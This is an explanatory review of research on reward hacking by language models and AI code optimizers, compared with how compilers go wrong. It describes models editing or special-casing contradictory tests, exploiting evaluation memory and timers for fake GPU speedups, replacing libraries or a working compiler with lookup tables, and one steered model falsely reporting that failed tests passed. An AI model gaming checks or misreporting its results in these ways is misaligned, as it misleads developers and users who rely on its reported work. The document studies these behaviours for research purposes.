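| GLM-5.1 | 25.9% | 56.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 28.5% | 50.7% |
| Average | 17.2% | 52.1% |

(The hack rate is the share of three-game runs with at least one hack, averaged over four kinds of loophole. The last column counts only games in which the model did not hack.)

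The models that struggle most with the games don't hack the most. Gemma won the smallest share of its honest games and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the largest, but they hacked about equally often. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain why some models hack more than others, though it can still change how much a given model hacks.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found the same effect of difficulty in longer, more realistic work, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The hard tasks had the same loopholes as the standard ones, but solving a task honestly typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models hacked more on the hard tasks. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An increase as small as Claude's could be chance in a single model, but chance is very unlikely to explain an increase in all 13.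 The hard tasks also had tighter time limits and more decoy files, so the experiment can't show which kind of difficulty mattered.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) offers weaker support. It tested eight models on 20 programming tasks and found that more models tended to attempt hacking on harder tasks. But it measured difficulty by how much scores varied, and scores would not vary on a task that every model failed.

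### Tasks with no honest solution

The hardest tasks are those that nobody can complete honestly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such tasks for *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. In one, the correct answer was 2 but a test required 3. The researchers told models to follow the instructions and not to change the tests, so a model could pass only by cheating.

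GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, cheated on 76% of the altered tasks from SWE-bench, which involve fixing bugs in real software projects. It cheated on 2.9% of the altered puzzles from LiveCodeBench. None of these tasks or puzzles could be solved honestly, so difficulty can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that GPT-5 had several files and a full set of tools for the SWE-bench tasks, but no tools for the puzzles.

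The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, giving GPT-5 a way to hand the problem to a person cut its cheating from 54% to 9%, but the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Some models will therefore report an impossible task instead of cheating if they have an accepted way to do so.

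Letting models submit several times and see which tests failed raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. It also raised the success rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used the same benchmark to test whether failure itself can lead a model to cheat. They had models write stories, none involving cheating, about everyday tasks going well or badly, and compared the models' internal activity for the two kinds of story. They used the difference to measure how badly a task is going. In the open model Qwen3.6-27B, this measure rose over the ten turns before a cheat but barely changed in runs without cheating.

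The researchers then changed the model's internal activity directly. On one impossible task, reducing the "going badly" signal lowered the cheating rate from 97% to 39%. On another, increasing it raised the rate from 41% to 87%. This is good evidence that difficulty can produce cheating in a model without any further training. After a moderate reduction, the model still recognized that the tests were impossible, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. A larger reduction stopped the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs this was because the model repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed.

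The pattern may not hold for all models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was just as high in runs that failed without hacking as in runs that ended in a hack.

### Harder tasks with fewer hacks

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found less hacking on a harder benchmark. They trained small models on a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models could edit both the file containing the numbers and the file containing the test. In one example, a model failed to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, so it changed the target to 175, which it had reached.

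The researchers then gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval and from LeetCode, which is harder. Up to three tests were visible for each problem, and another language model judged whether solutions cheated, for instance by copying the expected answers. These are the shares of cheats among solutions that passed the visible tests:

| Model | HumanEval | LeetCode |
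|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

The share of cheats among passing solutions fell even as honest solutions became rarer, so successful cheats must have declined even faster. If a model cheated equally often on every problem, that share should have risen. For example, if Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced half as many honest passing solutions on LeetCode, its successful cheats must have fallen by a factor of more than seven.

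Khalifa and colleagues suggest that harder problems also make cheating harder. They did not test this, and copying three answers is not obviously harder when the problem is. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about difficulty than the games with adjustable levels do. But the comparison still counts against the idea that harder tasks always lead to more hacking.

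In the same study, whether a model learned to cheat also depended on the examples it saw before reinforcement learning. Six of the eight models did not learn to cheat when the researchers trained them on the game with reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then showed models about 15,600 example solutions before the reinforcement learning, 1.2% of which were cheats. Several of these six models now learned to cheat, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. When the researchers removed the cheats from the examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning, its cheating stayed near zero. The puzzles and the amount of reinforcement learning were the same in both cases, so neither difficulty nor optimization pressure explains the change. The cheats had come from another model, o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, so difficulty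 for one model may have led indirectly to cheating in another.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) report mixed results in *BAITBENCH*. They asked AI agents to predict values in tables of made-up data and planted a shortcut that raised the score on a public test but failed on new data. More data makes the real pattern easier to learn, and the overall hacking rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000. However, the answers in one of the three tasks were coin flips, so no honest method could reliably beat 50%. The agents hacked least on this task, at 16.3%, compared with 82.5% and 72.5% on the other two.

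The shortcuts in the coin-flip task were less convenient, which may explain the low rate. An agent had to either use the test answers, which the instructions forbade, or keep adjusting its predictions until the public score happened to rise. In the other two tasks, it could copy the value from a matching row in its training data.

### Failures without a consistent goal

A model can also fail a hard task without exploiting anything. Hägele and colleagues studied such failures in "The Hot Mess of AI" by dividing error into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which is not. Suppose a coding agent attempts a task 30 times and fails a certain test in 15 attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average result is 0.5:

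- Bias² is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, the squared distance between the average result and a pass.
- Variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the spread of individual results around the average.

The total error is 0.5, half of it from variance. If the agent failed all 30 times, the error would be 1, all of it from bias. Hägele and colleagues call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Models reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The long answers were much less consistent but about as accurate.

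However, unusually long reasoning may be a sign that a model has gone wrong rather than the cause of the inconsistency. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

These results are a good reason not to treat every failure on a hard task as evidence that a model has a goal of its own. A model that gives a different wrong answer each time is probably not working toward any of them. But repeating the same wrong answer doesn't prove that a model has a goal, since it may just be missing a fact.

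The results are weaker evidence about reward hacking, because a model can vary its methods while consistently pursuing the same goal. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 used several methods to pass tests: it edited them, created objects that counted as equal to anything, returned different answers on successive calls, and wrote special cases for the test inputs. Hägele and colleagues also measured error on programming tasks by how far a solution was from passing every test, so a hack that passed them all would count as error-free. They believe the rewards in their tasks had no meaningful flaws, and warn that bias could come to dominate where the reward is wrong.

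### Training on easier problems

Difficulty may matter even more during training, because it affects which answers the model produces, and the reward can reinforce only those. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using LeetCode problems and the `run_tests()` loophole from most of the SimHack runs.

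Researchers prepared sets of 992 problems that differed in average difficulty. Before training, the model's success rate was 20% on the hard set and 49% on the easy one. They trained the model ten times on each set, for 400 steps each time, and changed the order of the problems between runs.

All ten runs on the hard set ended in reward hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average with the easy set, and models trained on it solved about four percentage points more of the same test problems without hacking.

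The difference between ten runs and six could be due to chance. If the two sets were equally risky, a gap at least this large would appear about 9% of the time. The definition of a hacking run also favors the easy set. A run counted as hacking once hacks outnumbered correct answers, and a model that starts with more correct answers needs more hacks to reach that point. The definition can't explain the better honest performance on the test problems, however.

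To see whether easier problems had only delayed the hacking, the researchers continued the easy-set runs to 800 steps. Hacking and honest performance barely changed, which is further evidence that more training steps do not always mean more hacking. But the runs seem to have settled by step 400, so the extra steps may have changed the models very little. The researchers did not extend the hard-set runs, which had all ended in hacking already.

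The published averages imply that the researchers made the problem set easier by replacing roughly 290 problems that the model had almost never solved with about as many that it had always solved. The rest of the set was largely the same. The improvement may therefore have come mainly from removing problems on which a hack was the only answer likely to pass.

### Why rare successes favor hacks

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem, one of which is a hack. Passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, and the tests can't tell a hack from a correct answer. The hack's reinforcement, its score minus the average, then depends on how many of the other seven answers are correct:

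| Correct answers among the other seven | Average score | Reinforcement of the hack | Total reinforcement of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0 |

If every other answer is correct, the hack scores no better than average, so training does not reinforce it. If every other answer fails, training reinforces only the hack. Many training methods, including the one Wong and colleagues used, also divide each answer's difference from the average by the spread of the scores. This increases the contrast, so the hack receives about 0.8 when four of the other answers are correct and 2.6 when none are.

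The table covers one problem, but a hack such as replacing `run_tests()` works on every problem with the same loophole. A correct solution to one problem may help much less with the next. A model that learns a hack on the hardest problems can therefore end up using it on problems it could have solved honestly.

Easy problems can help only while the model is still training on them. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that hacking began earlier when the easy problems came first.

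A simple model shows how difficulty combines with the amount of training. Suppose hacks start as 0.1% of answers and each training step increases that rate by 5% times the share of problems the model can't solve honestly. If its honest success rate stays fixed, the time it takes for hacks to reach 1% of answers is:

| Honest success rate | Increase per step | Steps until hacks reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
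| 20% | 4% | 59 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 93 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 462 |

Hacking increases with more steps at every level of difficulty, but much faster on hard problems. In a real run, the honest success rate would also change. If the model quickly learned to solve the problems, they would become easier for it and hacks would spread more slowly. Hacks would face little competition from honest solutions if the model learned nothing.

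### Whether pressure matters "more" than difficulty

If pressure and difficulty multiply each other's effects, we can't attribute a fixed share of the result to either one. The hack rate in this example stays at 0.1% if the model gets no training steps, however hard the problems are, or if it always solves the problems, however long training lasts.

Thaman's results illustrate the difficulty of comparing the two. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and the same initial training. Afterwards, V3 learned mainly by imitating examples, while R1-Zero learned through reinforcement. Their hack rates were:

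| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Reinforcement learning seems to increase the effect of harder tasks when that effect is measured in percentage points, but to reduce it when measured as a ratio. Harder tasks added 3.3 percentage points to V3's rate and 8.4 to R1-Zero's, but they multiplied V3's rate by 6.5 and R1-Zero's by only 1.6. V3's ratio could be very different, because its rate on standard tasks is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%).

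Reinforcement learning appears to matter more than difficulty here, since it added 13.3 points even on the standard tasks. But this compares an entire training method with tasks that took about twice as many tool calls. Much harder tasks or shorter reinforcement learning could reverse this result. Optimization pressure and task difficulty have no common unit, so there is no neutral way to equate them. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

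Both effects also depend on an exploitable loophole. Thaman limited the models' access to files and made the checks stricter, which cut the average hack rate from 6.5% to 0.8% while the success rate stayed at about 83%.

The general question of whether pressure or difficulty drives behavior further from a specification is therefore not well posed. It becomes well posed when a developer with a particular model, loophole and set of problems asks whether halving the number of training steps would prevent more hacking than replacing the problems the model never solves. Answering that would take training runs of several lengths on problem sets of several difficulties, with hacking measured the same way in each. Wong and colleagues did part of this, but they tested longer training only on the easy set.

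## AI systems that optimize code

Some AI systems now do a compiler's job of making a program faster without changing what it does. A compiler applies rewrites that its developers meant to be valid for every input, but an AI system can change the program in any way, and usually only a test suite checks the result.

### Random search with a proof at the end

Superoptimizers, programs that search for the fastest version of a piece of code, are much older than language models. An early one, by Massalin, tried every short sequence of instructions, shortest first, and kept the first that matched the original program on a set of test cases. It reached sequences of 12 instructions, but only when limited to at most 15 kinds of instruction.

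Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, replaced the exhaustive search with a random one. Their system, STOKE, starts from compiled code without loops and repeats a short cycle:

1. Make a random change to the current version.
2. Calculate its cost, which is a penalty for wrong results plus an estimate of its running time.
3. Keep the change if the cost fell. If the cost rose, keep it with probability e^(−β × increase), where β is a constant.

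When β is 0.1, STOKE keeps a change that raises the cost by 10 about 37% of the time. For an increase of 50, the rate falls below 1%. Because STOKE keeps some changes that raise the cost, its search can pass through broken programs on the way to faster ones.

STOKE calculates the penalty by running each version on test inputs and counting the bits that differ from the original's output. A proof of equivalence would be more reliable, but the researchers' prover could check fewer than 100 versions a second, far too few for a random search. A proof also gives only a yes or no, while the bit count indicates how close a version is to correct.

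Tests alone would be a poor final check. Suppose the original function returns 1 if a 64-bit number is zero, and 0 otherwise. A version that always returns 0 is faster, and if no test uses zero, it passes them all and ranks best. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) describes relying on tests as accepting a "partial definition of correctness". STOKE therefore sends its most promising versions to a verifier, which tries to prove that they match the original on every input.

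STOKE's version of a multiplication routine from the cryptography library OpenSSL was 1.6 times as fast as GCC's at -O3 and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten code. GCC had used four multiplications where a single instruction was enough. The verifier proved the new version equivalent to the original. Strong, open-ended optimization can therefore be safe if a verifier proves the result equivalent to the original, but STOKE could produce such proofs only for code without loops.

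### Fake speedups on graphics chips

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips (GPUs). Sakana reported that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. Outside analysts could not confirm the speedups. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which sometimes let it avoid the correctness check.

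Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains one such exploit. KernelBench is a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks, and its checker compares each kernel's output with that of a reference program. If the checker reads the kernel's output from memory that still holds the reference program's answer, a kernel that does nothing appears correct. Other kernels did their work on a part of the GPU that the timer was not measuring.

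Sakana's researchers later published a revised system and much lower figures. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times after flawed tasks were excluded. The paper lists 88 of the 200 tasks as flawed.

Some of the fake speedups came from kernels that gave the right answer. One task ended with a softmax, a calculation that turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. The list had only one number, so the result was always 1. The generated kernel output 1 directly and ran 124 times as fast as the original. A compiler that detected the constant result could legitimately do the same. The fault was in the task, which specified a long calculation with a constant answer. Another kernel was 51 times as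 fast because the original program multiplied matrices inefficiently.

Rounding creates a different loophole. GPU calculations are slightly inexact, so tests have to accept small errors. If a test allows errors of up to 0.01 and every correct output is between −0.01 and 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, removed 43 tasks from KernelBench because of this and similar flaws.

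KernelBench's developers repaired most of the flawed tasks and added an option to use more varied random inputs. They also suggest comparing results with the chip's physical limits. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision they used. A kernel that seems to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds must therefore be skipping work or making the timer give a false reading.

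Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark that varies the inputs and starting conditions and measures time in several ways. On this benchmark, their system's best kernels for the forward pass ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

Other researchers have added human or automated review. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) checks for hidden work and timer tampering, but people still inspect any kernel that would set a new baseline, because new exploits keep appearing. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels for comparison. For each of 59 problems, it reviewed the fastest kernel for gaming and, if it found any, moved on to the next fastest.

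### More steps, wider gaps

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, that measured how often kernel optimization goes wrong. Three models from late 2025 worked on 43 kernel tasks for 100 steps each. The agents saw only how fast a kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put each kernel into a full training program and measured the program's speed. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel was faster by itself but did not speed up the full program, or failed in it.

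The gap between the two success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. The tasks stayed the same, so this is direct evidence that optimization pressure widened the gap.

However, the 73.8% overstates how much the models cheated. If an operation takes 2% of a program's running time, a legitimate kernel that doubles the operation's speed cuts the total by only 1%. Measurement noise can hide a saving that small, in which case the study would count the kernel as a hack. Some of the growth may also come from more kernels passing the first test as the search continued.

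Asking the models to review their own work for hacking did not reliably reduce it. Without reviews, the hacking rate was 78.5%. A 15% chance of a review after each step lowered the rate to 61.5%, but chances of 10% and 20% did not lower it. On a second set of tasks, reviewing every apparent improvement raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

### Shortcuts in real software

*GSO* (2025) uses 105 tasks from existing software projects. To solve one, a model must write a change that passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup.

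*hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes how GSO's developers later checked whether the models' solutions were hacks. They gave GPT-5 the tests, the expert's solution, the model's solution and a list of criteria, asked it several times whether the solution was a hack, and took the majority verdict. On average, 30% of attempts were hacks, and hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts. Hacks that also met the 95% speed requirement made up 1–5% of attempts.

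The 1–5% is a share of all attempts, so hacks can make up a larger share of apparent successes. If a model appears to solve 10% of the tasks and 3% of its attempts are successful hacks, 30% of its apparent successes are fake. GSO's leaderboard can now exclude hacks, which moved OpenAI's o3 from second place to sixth.

| Model | Task | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Speed up a function in NumPy, a mathematics library | Made Python load a different copy of NumPy and modified that one | The tests never ran the code it was supposed to improve |
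| GPT-5 | Speed up NumPy's exponential function | Replaced it with a table of answers for all 65,536 possible 16-bit numbers | Only the case in some tests became faster, and the function lost other features |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fetch rows quickly when their numbers are consecutive | Checked only the first, middle and last numbers | A request for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4 returns rows 0 to 4 |
| A Gemini model | Speed up Pydantic, a library for structured data | Deleted the code that registers new data types | Programs can no longer save some of their data |

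Claude's shortcut closely resembles a compiler bug because its safety check allows a case for which the fast method is wrong. In GCC and LLVM, such faulty checks are usually mistakes in rules that people meant to be correct, whereas the weaker check in Claude's shortcut made the code faster.

GPT-5's table is harder to classify because it gives the right value for every 16-bit number. GSO's developers acknowledge that what counts as a hack can be surprisingly ambiguous. Detectors also miss some hacks. *PerfAgent* (2026) found that GSO's detector catches common hacks that another benchmark's detector misses. But the other detector is useful for finding programs that detect whether they are being timed or tested and run different code in each case.

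### Patches for a broken compiler

AI systems can also repair compilers. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 334 bugs that developers had fixed in LLVM's middle end and tested five models on the 229 most recent. For each bug, the model received a program that triggered it and had to change LLVM so that the program compiled properly and hundreds of existing tests still passed.

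The best result came from GPT-5, whose patches passed the tests for 118 of the 229 bugs. An experienced LLVM developer then reviewed them and judged only 46 to be valid fixes:

| Type of bug | Bugs | Patches that passed | Valid patches | Valid share of passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 160 | 91 | 29 | 32% |
| Miscompilation | 69 | 27 | 17 | 63% |
| Total | 229 | 118 | 46 | 39% |

Some compiler crashes come from assertions, which are checks that developers add to stop the compiler when something has gone wrong inside it. Several patches "fixed" a crash by weakening the assertion. Others switched off an optimization in the case that failed, so compiled programs would run more slowly but still pass correctness tests.

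Passing patches for miscompilations were about twice as likely to be valid as those for crashes, possibly because the check was stronger. For miscompilations, the researchers used translation validation to compare the test program before and after optimization, whereas for crashes they checked mainly that the compiler no longer crashed. They did not test this explanation, and 27 patches is a small sample.

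GPT-5 also did worse on harder bugs. Its patches passed for 59% of the bugs that developers had fixed in one function, but for only 21% of those that needed changes to several files. It produced a valid patch for only one of the 23 multi-file bugs.

A single reviewer made these judgments, although LLVM's rules require only one approval. LLVM's reviewers accepted fewer than half of the human developers' original fixes for these bugs without asking for corrections. GPT-5's 39% looks less poor by comparison, though the two standards are not identical.

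GPT-5 dates from 2025, so current models would almost certainly pass more of the tests. But a higher score might not mean better repair skills, because the correct fixes are public. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined a similar benchmark of bugs that developers had already fixed. In 63% of its successful attempts, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the fix instead of working it out. Scores fell sharply when the testers hid the project's history and restricted internet access.

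### Compilers written by AI agents

In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents a written specification for a program and tests of its individual features. They withheld other tests that combined those features. One task was to write a C compiler.

In one run, OpenAI's agent Codex first wrote a real 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and printed answers Codex had obtained from GCC in advance. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program kept the version with the higher visible score, so it discarded the real compiler.

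Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked separately but failed in combination. Adding tests of feature combinations to the visible set reduced the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 to 9 percentage points for a database task, but widened it by 25 points for the C compiler. Better tests can show an agent which features are missing without enabling it to build them.

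Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in early 2026. They worked in parallel for two weeks, at a cost of almost $20,000. Claude's C Compiler can compile the Linux kernel and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and other feedback, and warns that the checks must be nearly perfect or Claude "will solve the wrong problem".

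When the agents got stuck compiling the Linux kernel, Carlini used GCC as a reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with CCC. If the kernel then failed, the fault was probably in one of the files CCC had compiled, and the script could narrow it down further.

CCC's optimizer is so weak that, with all its optimizations on, CCC produces slower code than GCC at -O0. It still miscompiled programs more often than GCC or LLVM. Regehr (2026), one of Csmith's developers, cites an early test in which CCC miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs (about 14%), compared with 7.5% for the worst LLVM version in Yang and colleagues' experiment and 0.0002% for the best. The comparison is rough because the CCC sample was small.

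Regehr then tested CCC with another random program generator, YARPGen, and asked Codex to fix each bug it exposed. After 11 fixes, testing found no miscompilations in about 200,000 more YARPGen programs or about 200,000 Csmith programs. Regehr had not used Csmith to find the 11 bugs, so its result shows that Codex had not merely fitted its fixes to YARPGen. With no failures in 200,000 tests, the failure rate on such programs is probably below 15 in a million.

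Lattner's earlier review for Modular, an AI software company, argued that CCC's design seemed aimed at passing tests and would not generalize well beyond them. Regehr's results, however, suggest that a few fixes were enough, at least for the parts of C these generators cover.

Most of the 11 fixes were in code that simplifies or speeds up programs, but the mistakes were basic, such as treating an unsigned number as signed. Regehr thinks a programmer who implemented C without reading the standard carefully would make them, and doubts that random testing ever found similar ones in GCC. CCC is further evidence that a compiler can be unreliable without optimizing much.

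Zhao and colleagues found a different gap in CCC. It accepted invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice, which is the main reason it passed 97.8% of their visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones. The test suite that guided its development contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it is better described as an untested requirement, since nothing suggests that the agents exploited the omission.

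Compilers written by people can also have many undiscovered bugs. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes how an engineer used Codex and Claude to test ptxas, which produces the final machine code for Nvidia's GPUs. In three days they found 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, though some of the failures probably share a cause.

### When the fastest version that passes wins

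Unlike GCC, a search that keeps the fastest program that passes the tests rewards some errors. Suppose that versions of a program that do the full work are at most twice as fast as the original, while a rare candidate skips the work, passes the tests and appears 50 times as fast. A longer search is more likely to find such a candidate, and any search that finds one will choose it over the versions that do the full work.

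An AI agent may also be able to change things outside the program. For example, o3 replaced the library that a benchmark was supposed to measure, which a GCC pass cannot do. Protecting the tests and the timer from the agent prevents this kind of hack, but not hacks within the program.

Code optimization is easier to check than most tasks that people give to AI systems, because the original program defines the right output for every input. Testers can generate new inputs and compare the results, as they do with compilers. For short pieces of code, they can also prove that the optimized version is equivalent to the original, as STOKE does.

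However, the original program does not define what counts as faster. SOL-ExecBench reports kernels that exploited a benchmark's repeated runs of the same calculation by saving information from one run for the next. If such a kernel recalculates whenever its input changes, it always gives the right answer and could be proved equivalent to the original. It would still be no faster in ordinary use, where the inputs keep changing.

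## How far compilers resemble model training

### Training as compilation

In *Software 2.0* (2017), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described training a neural network as a kind of compilation that "compiles the dataset into the binary". Developers collect examples of the behavior they want and choose an architecture, the fixed layout of the network's calculations. A computer then searches for parameters that reproduce the examples. When the network fails in some rare case, developers add examples of that case instead of editing code.

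Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, calls the parallel "quite a deep analogy". Combining the two accounts gives this comparison:

| Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Source code | Examples and architecture |
| Compiler | Training |
| Compiled program | Parameters |
| Processor that runs the program | Architecture |
| Variable | A neuron or a combination of neurons |

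(The architecture appears twice because Karpathy treats it as part of the source code and Olah treats it as the processor.)

*Compile by Training* (2026) uses training as the compiler. A user describes a function in plain language, and language models write examples. The system rejects malformed or incomplete batches and trains an adapter, a small add-on to a shared model, on the rest. One specification asks for a function that extracts research paper numbers from links containing `/pdf/`, but not from links containing `/abs/`. In the sample a language model wrote for it, the `/pdf/` link also ends in `.pdf`. A function that checked only for that ending would get the sample right but fail on a `/pdf/` link without it.

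Training examples specify what a function should do only for the inputs they contain, so in C terms, almost every input has undefined behavior. Trained networks often handle new inputs sensibly, but fitting the examples doesn't guarantee that they will.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, says that getting AI systems to do what people want is like translation. People describe their wishes with concepts such as "tree", but an AI system's internal model of the world may use very different ones. Wentworth argues that rewarding good translations doesn't solve the problem, because whoever gives the reward must already be able to recognize a good translation. Asking the AI to translate doesn't solve it either, because the AI might misunderstand that request too.

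Compiler developers have an easier job than people who train models because C and machine code both have written definitions, which determine when two programs mean the same thing. Every valid C program also has a translation into machine code. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes an extreme case in which human concepts would have no faithful translation into an AI's concepts, perhaps because a translation would be too long to fit in the system.

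One critic replied to Wentworth that people can try a system, see what it gets wrong and switch it off if necessary. Wentworth answered that the worst mistranslations look right in nearly every case, so trial and error is unlikely to expose them. Compiler testers have the same trouble finding bugs that only unusual programs trigger.

### Designed rewrites and open-ended search

GCC and LLVM apply rewrites that people intended to be valid for every input. Training adjusts a model's parameters in whatever direction improves the score, and nobody designs the method the model ends up using. *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025) observes that developers lack control over which algorithms a network learns and how to debug them.

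A network can be built without this search. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the parameters of small networks directly from plain-language specifications, with no training. They proved that 12 of 15 networks gave the right answer for every input in a stated range. The proof for one network, which verifies the check digit in a card number, covers all 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit numbers. Another network, which finds the day of the week, was at first wrong by one day for every date, until the researchers corrected a single constant.

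They also trained networks of the same design on examples, and proved that a network cannot learn to use an input that is zero in every example, however many examples it gets. Training adjusts each parameter in proportion to the input it multiplies, so a parameter whose input is always zero is never adjusted. For example, if a calendar network has a separate input for each century and its training dates include none from the 2300s, adding more dates from other centuries would not train the parameters for the 2300s input.

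An open-ended search makes unintended behavior more likely than the compiler record suggests. But reinforcement learning usually starts from a language model that already gives many sensible answers, and it does not explore every possible program. Even a random search can be safe if a verifier proves the result correct, as with the superoptimizer STOKE.

### A standard and a score

The C standard defines the output of every valid program, though not how long it takes to run or whether it leaves passwords in memory. A reward usually specifies much less of the behavior that developers want from a model.

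*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, shows that leaving some goals out of a reward is usually enough to make it unsafe. They call a reward unhackable if raising its average can never lower the average true reward. Suppose the true value of a report is its accuracy plus its completeness, each scored from 0 to 1, and the reward counts only accuracy. If the accuracy of a model's reports rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while their completeness falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the model earns more reward, but the true value falls from 1.7 to 1.1.

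Rewards can also include things they should leave out. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, a manager who wants reliable software might reward a model for each test it writes and get hundreds of useless tests.

Karpathy writes in *Verifiability* (2025) that traditional software automates what people can specify, while neural networks automate what they can verify. A task suits reinforcement learning if a model can restart it, attempt it many times and receive an automatic score for each attempt. None of these conditions requires the score to be right, so training can work just as efficiently on a bad reward.

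The narrower specification makes divergence more likely, but language models have the advantage that they can often infer what a person meant, while GCC cannot infer why a programmer wrote an overflow check. An instruction to report flawed tests stopped nearly all of GPT-5's cheating on Zhong and colleagues' impossible puzzles.

### Whether a fault is rewarded

GCC does not start applying a rule more often when the rule produces fast but wrong code. If GCC miscompiles one program in a million, it will still miscompile one in a million after a billion compilations, unless a developer changes the compiler.

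In training, a hack becomes more common when it succeeds. If each training step multiplies the odds of a hack by 1.05, a hack that starts as one answer in a million will make up half of all answers after about 283 steps. But the model has to produce the hack before training can reinforce it, and with 256 answers per step, a one-in-a-million answer turns up only about once every 3,900 steps. Depending on chance, the hack might appear early and spread, or never appear during the run. This is partly why SimHack could forecast the typical onset of hacking better than the onset in a particular run.

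Reinforcement can also remove faults. If the reward penalizes a hack, training makes the hack rarer even if no developer works out how the model produces it. A trained model is therefore more likely than a compiler to diverge from intended behavior where the reward has gaps, but may be less likely to do so where the reward is accurate.

### Locating the fault

Sun and colleagues found that most compiler bugs have short test cases and small fixes. Finding the faulty code still takes work. *Improving Compiler Bug Isolation by Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to rank the source files most likely to contain a fault. In tests on 120 real GCC and LLVM bugs, it isolated 57% to 340% more bugs than earlier tools. But once developers find a faulty check, they can read it, correct it and rerun the test suite.

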